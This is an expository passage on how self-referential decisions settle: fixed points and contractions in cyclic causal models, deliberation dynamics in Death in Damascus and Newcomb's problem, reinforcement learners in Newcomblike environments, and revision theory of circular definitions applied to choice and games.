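With several variables, the slope becomes a matrix. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, covers the linear case, X = BX + ε, where X is a list of variables, B holds the strength of each influence and ε stands for outside disturbances. Updating converges from every starting point exactly when all the eigenvalues of B are less than 1 in size. (An eigenvalue is a factor by which the matrix stretches vectors in some direction, possibly with a rotation.) In a loop of two variables, where Y affects X with strength a and X affects Y with strength b, a unique solution exists whenever ab ≠ 1, but updating converges only if |ab| < 1.

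For instance, let X = 2Y + 1 and Y = X. The only solution is X = Y = −1. If both variables start at 0 and update together, X takes the values 1, 1, 3, 3, 7, 7 and keeps growing without bound. The system therefore has one answer on the equilibrium view and none on the limit view.

Ni also stresses that the disturbance has to stay the same throughout the updating, and this applies to self-simulation too. Suppose the robot with the rule 0.2 + 0.6p also responds to its battery, which adds a small random amount e to each output. If every copy uses the same battery reading, the limit shifts by e/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5e. If every copy draws a fresh reading, the disturbances partly cancel, and the outputs keep varying around 0.5 with a standard deviation only 1.25 times that of e. The limit agrees with the decision equation's solution only if all the copies face the same situation, as the equation assumes.

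A contraction rules out all of these failures. In *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions*, Saha, Rathore and Garain (2025) prove that if a causal model's equations, taken together, form a contraction for every value of the disturbances, the model is uniquely solvable for every subset of its variables. This means that for any group of variables, once all the others have fixed values, exactly one set of values for the group satisfies the group's own equations.

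To prove this, we hold the other variables fixed and compare two settings of the group. The whole model brings them closer by the factor k, and ignoring the outputs outside the group can only reduce the remaining distance. The group's equations are therefore also a contraction, so Banach's theorem applies to them. Fisher wanted every smaller model to pass his test, and in principle he had to test them one at a time. If the whole model is a contraction, they all pass automatically. Otherwise, a loop that settles when left alone may stop settling when someone fixes one of its variables.

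Their second theorem covers what they call shift-scale interventions, which can change a variable's equation without cutting the variable off from its causes. The equation Xⱼ = fⱼ becomes Xⱼ = aⱼfⱼ + bⱼ. An ordinary intervention do(Xⱼ = x) is the special case where aⱼ is 0 and bⱼ is x. If every scale factor aⱼ has absolute value at most 1, the altered model is still a contraction with the same k, so it has a unique solution. The theorem also covers a pair of models that share the same disturbances, so one can compare what happened with what would have happened under the change.

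Their example has consumption C = 0.5I + 1 and income I = 0.4C + 0.5, plus random disturbances that average 0. Without the disturbances, and with both variables starting at 0, repeated updating gives C = 1, 1.25, 1.45 and 1.5, and converges to C = 1.5625 and I = 1.125. A reform then multiplies the right side of the income equation by 0.8 and adds 1. The new solution is about 2.02 for consumption and 2.05 for income, and updating converges to it from any starting values.

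For scale factors above 1, Saha and colleagues can guarantee a unique solution only if the largest factor times k is still below 1. The robot with k = 0.6 shows what may happen beyond that limit. If it is rewired so that its outputs lie 1.5 times as far from one half, its rule becomes 0.05 + 0.9p, which is still a contraction with one solution, at 0.5. If they instead lie twice as far from one half as the original outputs, the rule becomes 1.2p − 0.1, with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. This rule has three solutions, at 0, 0.5 and 1, and the starting guess again determines which one the repeated simulation reaches.

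Saha and colleagues acknowledge that the condition is demanding. It has to hold over the whole range of the variables, and many realistic systems with feedback violate it in places even though they have only one equilibrium. Saha and colleagues also take no position on what a loop means. They call the update-rule reading one natural interpretation and state their results for the equations alone.

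*Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models* (2017) is the more direct source for an exact match between the process and the equations. It starts with a linear process that runs in discrete steps with constant disturbances. If the process is a contraction, the paper derives a structural model that gives the correct equilibria under each intervention it considers.

### Deciding how to decide

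So far the unknown has been a number or a short list of numbers. Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, studied a regress in which the unknown is a set of options. Suppose an agent can take either $100 or a prize that is worth nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 otherwise. The agent can understand this rule without knowing what the prize is worth, so it also has the option of trying to work out whether the number is prime. But it may be unsure how hard that would be, so it could first look for a book of algorithms, and it may be unsure how to choose the book.

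An economist who assumes that an agent picks the best way of deciding seems to assume away the limits on reasoning that the model was meant to capture. Assuming instead that the agent picks the best way of choosing how to decide raises the same objection.

Lipman turns this into a search for a fixed point. Let A be the set of basic actions. For any set of options O, let T(O) be the options available to the agent once the model includes its ways of resolving its uncertainty about O. A complete model needs a set O such that O = T(O), so that every way of thinking further about the options is already one of them. The regress is the sequence A, T(A), T(T(A)) and so on, which has the same form as self-simulation with A as the starting guess.

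This sequence does not generally reach a fixed point, even after infinitely many steps. The set of everything that appears at any finite level is not a fixed point, because applying T to it adds a new procedure. This procedure runs a calculation available at the bottom level, then one that only becomes available at the next level, and so on up through all the finite levels. It is new because no finite level contains the whole procedure, although each of its steps belongs to one.

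Limiting the number of steps may not help. If a calculation can have infinitely many outcomes, a two-step procedure can follow each outcome with a calculation from a different level. Lipman finds that the ordinary sequence is enough if each calculation has finitely many possible outcomes and draws on finitely many aspects of the agent's uncertainty, and if the number of steps has a finite limit. He preferred to do without these restrictions.

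Instead he continued the sequence transfinitely, using ordinals, which extend the counting numbers past infinity. The stage after all the finite ones collects their contents, the next stage applies T to that collection, and so on, with a new collection at each later limit. He proves that some stage is a fixed point by going far enough that no single procedure has enough possible histories to reach past every earlier stage. Any procedure that T could add must then have appeared already. The proof requires a cap, possibly infinite, on how many aspects of its uncertainty the agent can learn about in one calculation.

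The robot that halves its prediction is a simple example of the same problem. Its output reaches 0 after infinitely many levels, but applying the rule once more gives 1. Continuing transfinitely would not help, because the outputs would fall from 1 towards 0 again, and this would repeat forever. Lipman's sequence cannot cycle like this because his sets only grow.

Lipman's solution gives up the procedure that the agent could follow, which made the limit view attractive. He states explicitly that the modeller, not the agent, goes through the regress. His theorem shows that a suitable set of options exists but not how to construct it, and no procedure in the set can resolve all the uncertainty about itself.

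## Deliberation that moves in small steps

The robot that reverses its predictions never settles if it adopts the output of each simulation as its next prediction. It does settle if it moves only part of the way. Suppose it replaces a prediction p with

p + c(r(p) − p)

where c is the step size. A step size of 1 is ordinary repeated simulation. With r(p) = 1 − p and c = 0.25, a prediction of 0 becomes 0.25, then 0.375, then 0.4375, and so on towards 0.5.

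The step size doesn't change the solutions, because the correction is zero exactly when r(p) = p. It does affect which solutions are attracting. If r has slope m at a solution, the new rule has slope 1 + c(m − 1) there. When m is below 1, a small enough c puts this slope between −1 and 1, so the solution is attracting by the slope test. When m is above 1, the new slope is above 1 for every positive c. Small enough steps therefore prevent overshooting, but they can't make the valve robot's best solution attracting, because r has a slope of 1.5 there.

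Skyrms built a theory of rational choice on gradual movement of this kind in *The Dynamics of Rational Deliberation* (1990). The agent starts with a probability for each of its own acts. It works out which act looks better given those probabilities, shifts some probability towards that act, and evaluates the acts again, because the shift gives it new evidence about what it will do. It stops when the acts are tied, or when one act has all the probability and still looks best. Skyrms requires these shifts to "seek the good", as Armendt (2019) explains in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*. Only acts that look better than the agent's current overall expectation may gain probability, and their total probability must rise.

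The points where deliberation stops are equilibria. The idea of looking for an equilibrium in a single person's choice came before the dynamics. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, credits the idea to Richard Jeffrey, who called it ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent who has become sure of doing it.

### Death in Damascus

The standard test case is a problem in which neither act is ratifiable. Tereza meets Death in Damascus, and he tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or she can flee to Aleppo. Death has already written a city in his appointment book, using a prediction that is right 99% of the time, and she will die if she is in that city. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives a version where survival is worth 10 and the journey costs 1:

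| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 0 | 10 |
| Flee | 9 | −1 |

Causal decision theory evaluates an act by what it can bring about. Tereza can't change the appointment book, so the theory weighs each outcome by how likely she currently thinks it is that Death will be in each city, and uses the same weights for both acts. Her own inclinations still matter, because they are evidence about what Death predicted. Let f be her probability of fleeing. Her probability that Death will be in Aleppo is then

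q = 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f) = 0.01 + 0.98f

Staying is worth 10q and fleeing is worth 9(1 − q) − q, or 9 − 10q. The advantage of fleeing is therefore 9 − 20q, which is

8.8 − 19.6f

This is zero at f = 0.449. Below that, fleeing looks better, and above it, staying does.

If Tereza jumps to whichever act looks better, she keeps switching, because she concludes that she should flee whenever she is sure she will stay, and that she should stay whenever she is sure she will flee. Her best-response rule returns 1 for inputs below 0.449 and 0 for inputs above it, the same kind of jump as in Demski's paradoxical claim.

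Now let her move by c times the advantage at each step, stopping at 0 or 1 if a step would take her past it:

f → f + c(8.8 − 19.6f)

Each step multiplies her distance from 0.449 by 1 − 19.6c, so by the slope test c has to be below 2/19.6, or about 0.102, for her to settle there. Here are two step sizes on either side of the limit, both starting from even odds:

| Step | c = 0.05 | c = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
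| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.450 | 0.380 |
| 2 | 0.449 | 0.542 |
| 3 | 0.449 | 0.323 |
| 4 | 0.449 | 0.619 |
| 5 | 0.449 | 0.219 |
| 6 | 0.449 | 0.761 |
| 7 | 0.449 | 0.028 |
| 8 | 0.449 | 1 |
| 9 | 0.449 | 0 |

With the smaller step, she gets almost to 0.449 immediately. With the larger step, she overshoots by more each time, and from step 8 onwards she alternates between certainty that she will flee and certainty that she will stay. Both columns have the same payoffs, beliefs about Death, starting guess and solution, so the step size alone determines whether her deliberation ends.

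Philosophers often avoid this by letting deliberation run continuously. Then f follows df/dt = 8.8 − 19.6f (with time in suitable units) and approaches 0.449 from any starting point without overshooting. Armendt points out that continuous deliberation about Death in Damascus is sure to converge but never shows the back-and-forth that makes the story gripping. Discrete steps may show it, and he adds that shrinking them over time can guarantee convergence. Step sizes of 0.12, 0.06, 0.04, 0.03 and so on work here, but the steps must not shrink too fast. If Tereza starts at 0 with a step size of 0.02 and halves it each time, she settles near 0.27, where fleeing still looks better by about 3.5.

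It is hard to say what would make one step size the right one. Multiplying every payoff in the table by ten would leave Tereza's preferences the same but lower the limit on c to about 0.0102. So her beliefs and desires don't fix c, and a theory of what she ought to do needs either another basis for choosing c or an argument that its value makes no difference.

Khan reports a different end point for this problem, 0.474, and attributes it to the method of the philosopher James Joyce with the same 99% reliability. The table does not yield that figure. The acts tie only when Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.45. If Death's predictions have reliability ρ, that requires f = 0.5 − 0.05/(2ρ − 1), which is 0.449 at 99% reliability and at most 0.45 for any reliability above one half. Khan's figure may come from a slightly different table, since the answer would be 9/19, or about 0.474, if Death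 never made mistakes and dying in Aleppo scored 0 instead of −1. Khan's main argument works just as well with 0.449.

### What an undecided end state means

At 0.449, Tereza values both acts at 4.5, so she has no reason to revise her probabilities further. There is less agreement about what she has decided at that point.

On one reading, she hasn't decided anything. Khan notes that in the models of Skyrms and Huttegger she can only stay or flee, so an end state between the two is indecision. *Dynamic Deliberation*, a discussion of Skyrms's model, softens this slightly by treating such a state as a "default mixed act", the best estimate of how she would act if forced to choose at that moment. *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)* sets out a view on which causal decision theory should recommend indecision here. On that view, the theory mainly recommends states of mind, and in nearly every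 realistic case the recommended state is a resolution to do one particular thing.

Arntzenius (2007), in *No Regrets*, counts the end state as a decision. He starts from the principle that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting her choice, but Tereza would regret either act as soon as she became sure of it. For him, a mixed decision is simply having certain probabilities for one's acts when deliberation ends, and it requires no coin or other chance device. He admits that this is odd, since decision theory can then be used to assess a person's probabilities but not to determine which act is rational.

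Arntzenius also drops the idea that an ideally rational person deliberates in steps, since she would never have the wrong probabilities in the first place. He treats the dynamics as a "crutch" for seeing that an equilibrium exists. If there are several equilibria, she should be in one such that no other has higher utility. This is very close to Demski's pair of constraints, and it puts Arntzenius on the equilibrium side of the dispute even though his theory starts from an account of how probabilities change during deliberation.

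Joyce keeps the movement and justifies it. As Armendt reports his view, a person should use all the relevant information she can get for free. Each time Tereza evaluates her acts, she gets new information about where Death is, until the acts are tied. She should not choose before then, but once they are tied she may pick either. Khan adds that if she has a chance device, she can set it to the equilibrium probability and let it choose. That mixed act is the only option she would not want to revise after choosing it. This helps less than it seems, because the story can be changed so that Death notices anyone who randomises and finds them wherever they are.

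Armendt himself drops the requirement to reach equilibrium. Causal decision theory gives a verdict at every stage of deliberation, and each verdict is correct for the agent's beliefs at that stage. His main example is Andy Egan's Murder Lesion problem. Mary is considering whether to shoot a rival. She values hitting him at 10, missing at −10 and not shooting at 0. A brain lesion tends to cause both attempts at murder and bad aim. Mary thinks she probably lacks the lesion, so shooting looks better, but leaning towards shooting is evidence that she has it, and then refraining looks better. Egan concludes that causal decision theory is wrong to recommend shooting. Armendt replies that Egan stops the deliberation after one step without a reason. After one more step, Mary would be about to refrain, and so would think she probably doesn't have the lesion.

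This seems a good reply to Egan, but much then depends on when deliberation happens to stop. Armendt accepts that, and for problems like Tereza's he recommends the shortcut of noticing that the acts will end up tied and just picking one. But the tie holds only while her probability stays at 0.449, and picking an act changes that probability. Joyce (2009) distinguishes two relevant principles. The strong one forbids any choice that she knows she will regret, while the weak one forbids such a choice only if some alternative would bring no regret. If staying and fleeing are the only options, the strong principle forbids both and the weak one allows both.

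If Death's predictions are right 99% of the time even about people who end up at 0.449, Tereza's average payoff is 0.1 when she stays and −0.9 when she flees, or about −0.35 overall, not 4.5. She would average 4.5 only if Death could predict her probabilities but not her choice. A causal theorist can reply that 4.5 is the right figure for someone who can't change the appointment book, but it should not be taken as a forecast of how people like her will fare.

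More recent work has added attitudes to risk. Solomon, in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, examines how dynamic deliberation combines with Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility.

### When the route decides the verdict

The dynamics matter more for evidential decision theory, where philosophers have used them to try to reconcile it with causal decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, evidential theory recommends taking one box and causal theory recommends taking both. Ellery Eells argued that a self-aware evidential agent would also take both. On his account, whatever allowed the predictor to foresee her act must work through her beliefs and desires, so once she knows those, her act gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box.

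Let the gap be the difference between her probability that the million is there if she takes one box and her probability that it is there if she takes both. On the evidential theory, the advantage of taking both boxes is

$1,000 − $1,000,000 × gap

so two-boxing wins only if the gap is below 0.001. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains why Skyrms doubted that deliberation would get there. Skyrms assumed that the gap closes as the agent becomes certain of either act. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is 3.92p(1 − p), where p is her probability of taking both boxes. It is 0.98 when she is on the fence. The acts tie where p is about 0.0003 and again where it is about 0.9997, and only the lower of these ties is attracting. Unless she starts out almost sure of taking both boxes, she drifts down to 0.0003 and stays there, nearly certain of taking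 one box but never completely.

Huttegger objects that she has no good reason to stop thinking at that point. The acts are tied, but they are still evidence about the box, so she has more to learn about herself. He therefore lets the gap shrink by its own rule, independently of p. It eventually falls below 0.001, and from then on taking both boxes looks better at every value of p. She may lean towards taking one box for a while, depending on how fast p and the gap change, but she ends up taking both.

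Huttegger does not claim that the gap always closes. The agent may suspect that the predictor knows something about how she makes decisions that she can't find out by introspection. Even a small remaining gap matters with these payoffs. If it is 0.002, taking one box has the higher expected payoff, by $1,000. Huttegger answers that such an agent does not regard her choice as resting purely on her own reasons, so she is in an uncomfortable position whichever theory she uses.

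Khan applies the same model to Death in Damascus and finds that the details now matter. Let u be Tereza's probability that Death is in Aleppo if she flees, and v her probability that he is there if she stays. On the evidential theory, the advantage of fleeing is

9 − 10(u + v)

At the start u is 0.99 and v is 0.01, so staying is ahead by 1. Self-knowledge brings u and v together, but Huttegger's rule does not specify where they meet. Khan thinks it most reasonable for them to move equally, because both express the same fact about Death's reliability. In that case they meet at 0.5, staying is worth 5 and fleeing 4, and Tereza becomes certain of staying. But if only u moved, falling to 0.01, fleeing would be ahead by 8.8 and she would become certain of fleeing.

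The difference comes from where the two options tie. In Newcomb's problem, they tie at a gap of 0.001, just to one side of the states with no gap, so every route that closes the gap ends where two-boxing is better. In Death in Damascus, they tie where u + v = 0.9. This plane of indifference, as Khan calls it, cuts across the states with no gap, so some routes end on the side where Tereza stays and others on the side where she flees. She would reach the causal theorist's mixture only if u and v met at exactly 0.45 while her probability of fleeing was exactly right, which would take a very particular pair of speeds.

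Khan's preferred route also makes the evidential agent sensitive to small costs. If the journey cost 0.01 instead of 1, the tie would lie at u + v = 0.999. Tereza starts at 1, so she would still become certain that she will stay, while the causal equilibrium would be within a thousandth of even odds.

### Learners in a world that reacts to them

A learning system that adjusts its behaviour after each reward goes through a similar gradual revision, driven by experience instead of reflection. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), study what happens when the world responds to the system's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it acts, as well as to the act it takes. They mention self-driving cars. If other drivers know that a certain type of car is careful, they may cut it off more often, even on a day when it would have driven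 aggressively.

They call such an environment a Newcomblike decision process. Their learner keeps an estimate of the reward for each act and favours the act with the highest estimate. An epsilon-greedy learner almost always takes that act and otherwise tries another at random. A softmax learner gives each act a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where Q is its estimated reward and T is a temperature. As T falls over time, small differences between estimates have a larger effect on these probabilities.

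Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner's policy converges, and its estimates become accurate, then the policy is ratifiable, meaning that every act it still takes is a best act given the policy. A ratifiable policy can earn less reward than one that is not ratifiable. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the average reward for one-boxing is 10 times the learner's probability of one-boxing, and two-boxing always earns 5 more than that. The only ratifiable policy is to always take both boxes, which earns 5, although always taking one box would earn 10.

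A ratifiable policy exists whenever the environment responds continuously, but the learner may be unable to reach it. In symmetric Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. An epsilon-greedy learner always puts nearly all its probability on one city, so its policy never converges. A softmax learner can do better. Bell and colleagues tested one on an asymmetric version where meeting Death in Aleppo still pays 5, so the ratifiable policy is to go there two thirds of the time. They lowered the temperature as n^(−α), where n counts the rounds, and ran at least 20,000 simulations for each value of α. The learner reliably found the ratifiable policy when the temperature fell slowly enough. As with Tereza's steps, the speed of adjustment determined whether the process settled but did not change the solution.

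Slow cooling does not help in a game that Bell and colleagues call the Repellor Problem. The game has three acts, and the only ratifiable policy is to play each a third of the time. Near that policy, an act earns more if the learner already plays it slightly more often than the others, so small imbalances grow. Further out, each act's reward is the probability of the next act in a cycle, so the act the learner plays most makes a different act the most rewarding, and the policy keeps shifting. Bell and colleagues prove that a softmax learner's policy almost surely never converges in this game.

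Sometimes the policy keeps changing but the share of rounds in which the learner takes each act settles. Even these shares seem not to settle in a version of rock-paper-scissors where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays each move with the same probability as the learner. A learner that mostly plays rock faces an opponent that mostly plays rock, so paper usually wins when the learner occasionally tries it, and the learner switches to paper. Then scissors looks better, and then rock again. The learner's estimates are averages over its whole history, so each switch takes longer to happen than the one before. In five runs of an epsilon-greedy learner, the share of rounds in which it played rock kept rising and falling in longer and longer cycles. Bell and colleagues believe this share never settles but could not prove it.

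The learner would do better to play the same move every time, which always draws and so averages 0, than to adopt the only ratifiable policy, an even mixture, which averages −3. It leaves the better policy because it evaluates single acts against an opponent that its current policy has already shaped. A learner that estimated the value of whole policies could in principle avoid this problem, though Bell and colleagues say it is not yet clear how practical that would be.

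## Following the revision from every starting guess

The limit view needs a starting guess, which the decision equation doesn't provide. One response is to try every possible guess and accept only the conclusions that hold wherever the process ends up. This idea comes from revision theory, which Anil Gupta and Nuel Belnap set out in their 1993 book *The Revision Theory of Truth*.

Gupta and Belnap studied sentences about their own truth, such as the liar, "This sentence is not true". If we guess that the liar is not true, then things are as it describes, so we should conclude that it is true. If we guess that it is true, we should conclude that it is not. With "This sentence is true", we reach the same conclusion we guessed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Revision Theory of Truth*, their revision theory is meant to model this reasoning rather than block it. They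 treat truth as one of many concepts with circular definitions, and they hold that a circular definition provides a rule for revising guesses about what the concept applies to.

Applying this to an agent that simulates itself extends their theory only slightly, because a response rule also turns guesses into revised guesses.

### A definition that settles in two revisions

An ordinary definition gives a condition, and the defined word applies to whatever meets it. In a circular definition the condition contains the defined word, so we can't check the condition without first guessing where the word applies. Gupta, in *Finite Circular Definitions*, calls such a guess a hypothesis and defines four further terms:

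- The revision rule, δ, turns a hypothesis h into δ(h), the set of things that meet the condition if h is right.
- A revision sequence is h, δ(h), δ(δ(h)) and so on.
- A hypothesis is reflexive if one or more revisions lead back to it.
- A sentence is valid if it is true under every reflexive hypothesis.

In a decision equation, δ is the response rule, and the hypothesis after n revisions is the output of self-simulation at depth n. A solution is a hypothesis that a single revision leaves unchanged. Hypotheses in longer cycles return after more than one revision, so they are reflexive too and also count in determining what is valid.

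One of Gupta's examples defines a predicate G using two named things, a and b:

Gx =df [x = a and (Ga or Gb)] or [x = b and neither Ga nor Gb]

We can read this as a decision. The agent does a if it predicts that it will do at least one of the two acts, and b if it predicts that it will do neither. There are four possible hypotheses about a and b:

| Starting hypothesis | After one revision | After two revisions | After three revisions |
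|---|---|---|---|
| neither is G | {b} | {a} | {a} |
| {a} | {a} | {a} | {a} |
| {b} | {a} | {a} | {a} |
| {a, b} | {a} | {a} | {a} |

Guesses about anything else make no difference, because the condition mentions only a and b. Every hypothesis therefore becomes {a} within two revisions, and {a} is the only reflexive hypothesis. So "a is G" is valid, and "b is not G" is true whenever a and b are different.

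Gupta and Belnap also give a method for proving this without listing hypotheses. Each line of a proof carries a stage number. If something meets the condition at stage i, we may infer that it is G at stage i + 1, and the reverse inference is allowed too. If at least one of a and b is G at stage i, then a is G at stage i + 1 and so again at stage i + 2. If neither is G at stage i, then b is G at stage i + 1, so a is G at stage i + 2. For definitions like this one, the method proves all the valid sentences and no others.

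Saul Kripke's theory of truth suggests a different treatment. In the version that uses supervaluation, we begin with nothing settled and settle a claim only if it comes out the same way under every hypothesis compatible with what we have settled so far. Here "a is G" comes out false under the hypothesis that neither a nor b is G, and true under the other three hypotheses. "b is G" comes out the opposite way each time. Neither claim is ever settled, so "a is G" does not count as true.

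The two methods differ after the first revision. By then, exactly one of a and b is G on every hypothesis, which guarantees {a} at the next step. Supervaluation carries forward only the individual claims that are settled, not this either/or fact, so it still includes the hypothesis that neither is G. Gupta thinks such cases make some rival treatments of circularity much less plausible. A defender of Kripke could reply that nothing outside the circle supports the claim that a is G. But for predicting what a self-simulating agent with this rule will do, the revision theory gives the right answer at every depth from 2 onwards.

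### When finitely many revisions are enough

Gupta calls a definition finite if, in any given situation, some fixed number of revisions turns every starting hypothesis into a reflexive one. The number can vary from one situation to another. But he proves that each finite definition in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", has one bound that covers the number of revisions it needs in every situation, and another that covers the length of its cycles. In the example above, the bounds are 2 and 1.

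If there were no bound on the number of revisions, then for every length n, some situation would have a revision sequence whose first n hypotheses were all different. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, a set of sentences can all be true together if every finite subset can. Some situation would therefore have an infinite sequence that never repeated, which a finite definition rules out.

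No method can decide in general whether a definition is finite. Gupta shows this with a family of definitions whose revisions count upward from the empty hypothesis, giving {0}, {0, 1}, {0, 1, 2} and so on. In the nth definition, once the hypothesis contains a number that codes a proof of formula n in a simple system of arithmetic, the next revision is empty and the count begins again. The nth definition is therefore finite exactly when formula n has a proof. A general test for finiteness would also be a general test for provability in that system, and no such test exists.

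A search can still confirm that a definition is finite. For any proposed pair of bounds, the claim that they are large enough is a first-order sentence, and if it is a logical truth, a search through all proofs will eventually find a proof of it. If the definition is not finite, the search goes on forever. Maricarmen Martinez found that a definition of a one-place predicate is always finite if it uses only identity, names and other one-place predicates, such as "is red" but not "is taller than". With this vocabulary, a definition can pick out only finitely many different sets from any starting hypothesis, so the revisions must eventually repeat.

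An agent with finitely many acts doesn't need these theorems, because a sequence of predictions drawn from a finite list must eventually repeat. When the predictions are probabilities, the sequence may never repeat. For example, starting from a guess of 0, repeatedly applying the rule 0.2 + 0.6p gives values that approach 0.5, the only reflexive value, but never reach it.

Gupta warns that his account of validity makes sense only for finite definitions. It goes wrong, for example, with the agent that always names the whole number one higher than it predicted. This agent has no reflexive predictions, so "it names 7" and "it does not name 7" are both trivially true under every reflexive prediction.

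Some claims about probabilities hold after a fixed number of steps, whatever the starting guess. For example, under the rule 0.2 + 0.6p, the robot's probability is above 0.4 from depth 4 onwards. By contrast, the claim that the probability is below 0.5 is true at every depth if the starting guess is 0, and false at every depth if it is 1.

### Rational choice in games

Gupta and André Chapuis have both used circular definitions to explain rational choice in games. Bruni (2019), in *Addressing circular definitions via systems of proofs*, says roughly that an action is rational if it maximises the performer's utility against some rational action. In his example, Alice earns money by clicking "like" on clients' websites and has a new teammate, Bob. Their contract pays them more when they both like a site or both dislike it, so what is rational for Alice depends on what is rational for Bob, and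 vice versa.

Suppose a hypothesis names one act for each player. Each player then switches to the best reply to the other's act in that hypothesis. The table shows the next hypothesis under Bruni's contract and two variations. In the first variation, Alice earns 2 for liking a site and 1 for disliking it, whatever Bob does, and Bob earns 2 for agreeing with her and 0 for disagreeing. In the second, known as matching pennies, Alice earns 2 if they agree and Bob earns 2 if they differ.

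| Hypothesis (Alice, Bob) | Only Bob gains from agreeing | Alice gains from agreeing, Bob from differing | Both gain from agreeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| like, like | like, like | like, dislike | like, like |
| like, dislike | like, like | dislike, dislike | dislike, like |
| dislike, like | like, dislike | like, like | like, dislike |
| dislike, dislike | like, dislike | dislike, like | dislike, dislike |

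When only Bob gains from agreeing, every starting guess leads to both liking the site within two revisions, after which neither switches again. If we guess that both dislike it, for example, Alice switches at the first revision and Bob at the second. So it is valid that liking the site is rational for each of them.

In matching pennies, revision cycles through four hypotheses. If both like the site, Bob switches, Alice follows him, Bob switches back, and Alice follows again. All four are reflexive, so no act is valid for either player. In *Revision Forever!*, Löwe finds the same four-step pattern in the pair of sentences "the next sentence is false" and "the previous sentence is true". Game theory's usual solution to matching pennies is for each player to choose at random with equal chances. Revising hypotheses about acts never produces this solution, which is stated in terms of probabilities.

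Under Bruni's contract, the two hypotheses on which the players agree never change, while revision keeps switching between the other two. Again, no act is valid. The two unchanging hypotheses are Nash equilibria, since each player's act is a best reply to the other's.

The starting guesses must exclude the empty hypothesis, the hypothesis that no act is rational. Under it, there is no rational act to reply to, so it revises to itself. If it were admitted, no act would be valid in any game, not even in the one that settles. Bruni (2015), in *Some Remarks on the Finite Theory of Revision*, therefore excludes it and considers only hypotheses that appear in a diagram of the game.

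Gupta's account covers games where each player always has a single best reply. If two acts tie for best, both enter the revised hypothesis, which then no longer describes one way of playing. *A rational way of playing* (Bruni and Sillari, 2018) extends the account to such games with ideas from trembling-hand perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium that survives when players have a small chance of making mistakes.

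For example, suppose Alice and Bob each earn 1 if both like a site and nothing otherwise. If both dislike it, neither can gain or lose by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium in which each player's two acts are tied. Suppose also that a player who means to dislike a site likes it by mistake 1% of the time. If Alice expects Bob to aim for "dislike", liking is worth 0.01 to her and disliking is worth nothing. The same is true for Bob, so one revision takes them from both disliking the site to both liking it.

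Bruni and Sillari prove that in two-player games, the trembling-hand perfect equilibria correspond exactly to a property of the revision process. To make the account fully general, they add lexicographic choice, in which a player uses each further consideration only to break ties left by earlier ones. This is a gain in scope, but the small chance of mistakes is added to the circular definition of rational action and does not follow from it.

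### The same verdict from every guess, or none

Bruni describes two ways to deal with the choice of starting hypothesis. The first is to always start from the empty hypothesis, which represents someone who has not guessed anything yet. This would be useless for rational choice, because the empty hypothesis never changes there. The second is to admit every guess, because the definition gives no reason to prefer one, and keep only what holds in all the resulting sequences.

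Considering every starting guess removes the limit view's main difficulty, because two robots with the same wiring, goals and information get the same verdict even if one starts from 0.49 and the other from 0.51. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry connects this with the principle that facts that don't involve truth should determine what the concept of truth applies to.

The logician Aladdin Yaqūb rejects that principle. He agrees that no starting hypothesis is special, but argues that some sentences about truth can be true or false only in a world where "true" already applies to some things and not others. On his view, the facts that do not involve truth therefore do not settle whether those sentences are true. A similar position about agents would treat the starting guess as one more fact about the robot, which brings back the limit view and its difficulty over what an agent ought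 to do.

If every starting guess is admitted, there may be no verdict. Under the S-shaped rule 3p² − 2p³, different guesses lie in different basins of attraction, so neither "the motor turns on" nor "the motor stays off" holds for all of them. Bruni suggests more generally that drawing an unconditional conclusion from revision theory may go against its nature, because the theory reasons from hypotheses throughout. Unlike a logician, who can leave a sentence without a verdict, an agent has to act, so it would need a further rule. If that rule selected the solution with the highest utility, the result would be Demski's theory again.

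There may be no verdict even when the decision equation has exactly one solution. Suppose a commuter takes the train if she predicts that she will, drives if she predicts that she will take the bus, and takes the bus if she predicts that she will drive. Taking the train is the only solution, so the equilibrium view selects it. But the bus and the car form a cycle, so all three predictions are reflexive, and "she takes the train" is not valid.

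Roy Cook made a similar objection to the revision theory of truth. Löwe presents a short version with two sentences, "at least one of these two sentences is false" and "both of these sentences are false". The only consistent answer is that the first is true and the second false. But if we start by guessing that both are true, the revisions alternate between making both false and making both true. The first sentence is therefore false under some reflexive hypotheses.

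We could count only stable hypotheses, those that a revision leaves unchanged. The commuter would then take the train, and Alice and Bob would at least agree with each other under Bruni's contract. But matching pennies has no stable hypotheses about acts, so every claim about that game would be trivially valid.

Löwe treats the pattern of revisions itself as the analysis and would rather not reduce it to a single verdict. The pattern shows that the liar sentence has no stable value, that "This sentence is true" has two, and that Cook's case has one stable answer alongside a cycle. He compares this with game theory, where a game may have several Nash equilibria. This analysis works well for understanding a circular concept, but it does not determine which act an agent should perform.

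### Revising past every finite stage

Gupta and Belnap can also answer Cook by continuing the revisions transfinitely, as Lipman did with his sets of options. They have an independent reason to do so, which the 2015 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates with an endless list of sentences. The first sentence is a logical truth, and each later one states that the one before it is true. If we start by guessing that they are all false, the first becomes true after one revision, the second after two, and so on. Each sentence eventually becomes true and stays true, but at every finite stage some are still false, so the general claim "every sentence in the list is true" is never true at those stages. At the first infinite stage we can count the whole list as true, and the general claim becomes true one revision later.

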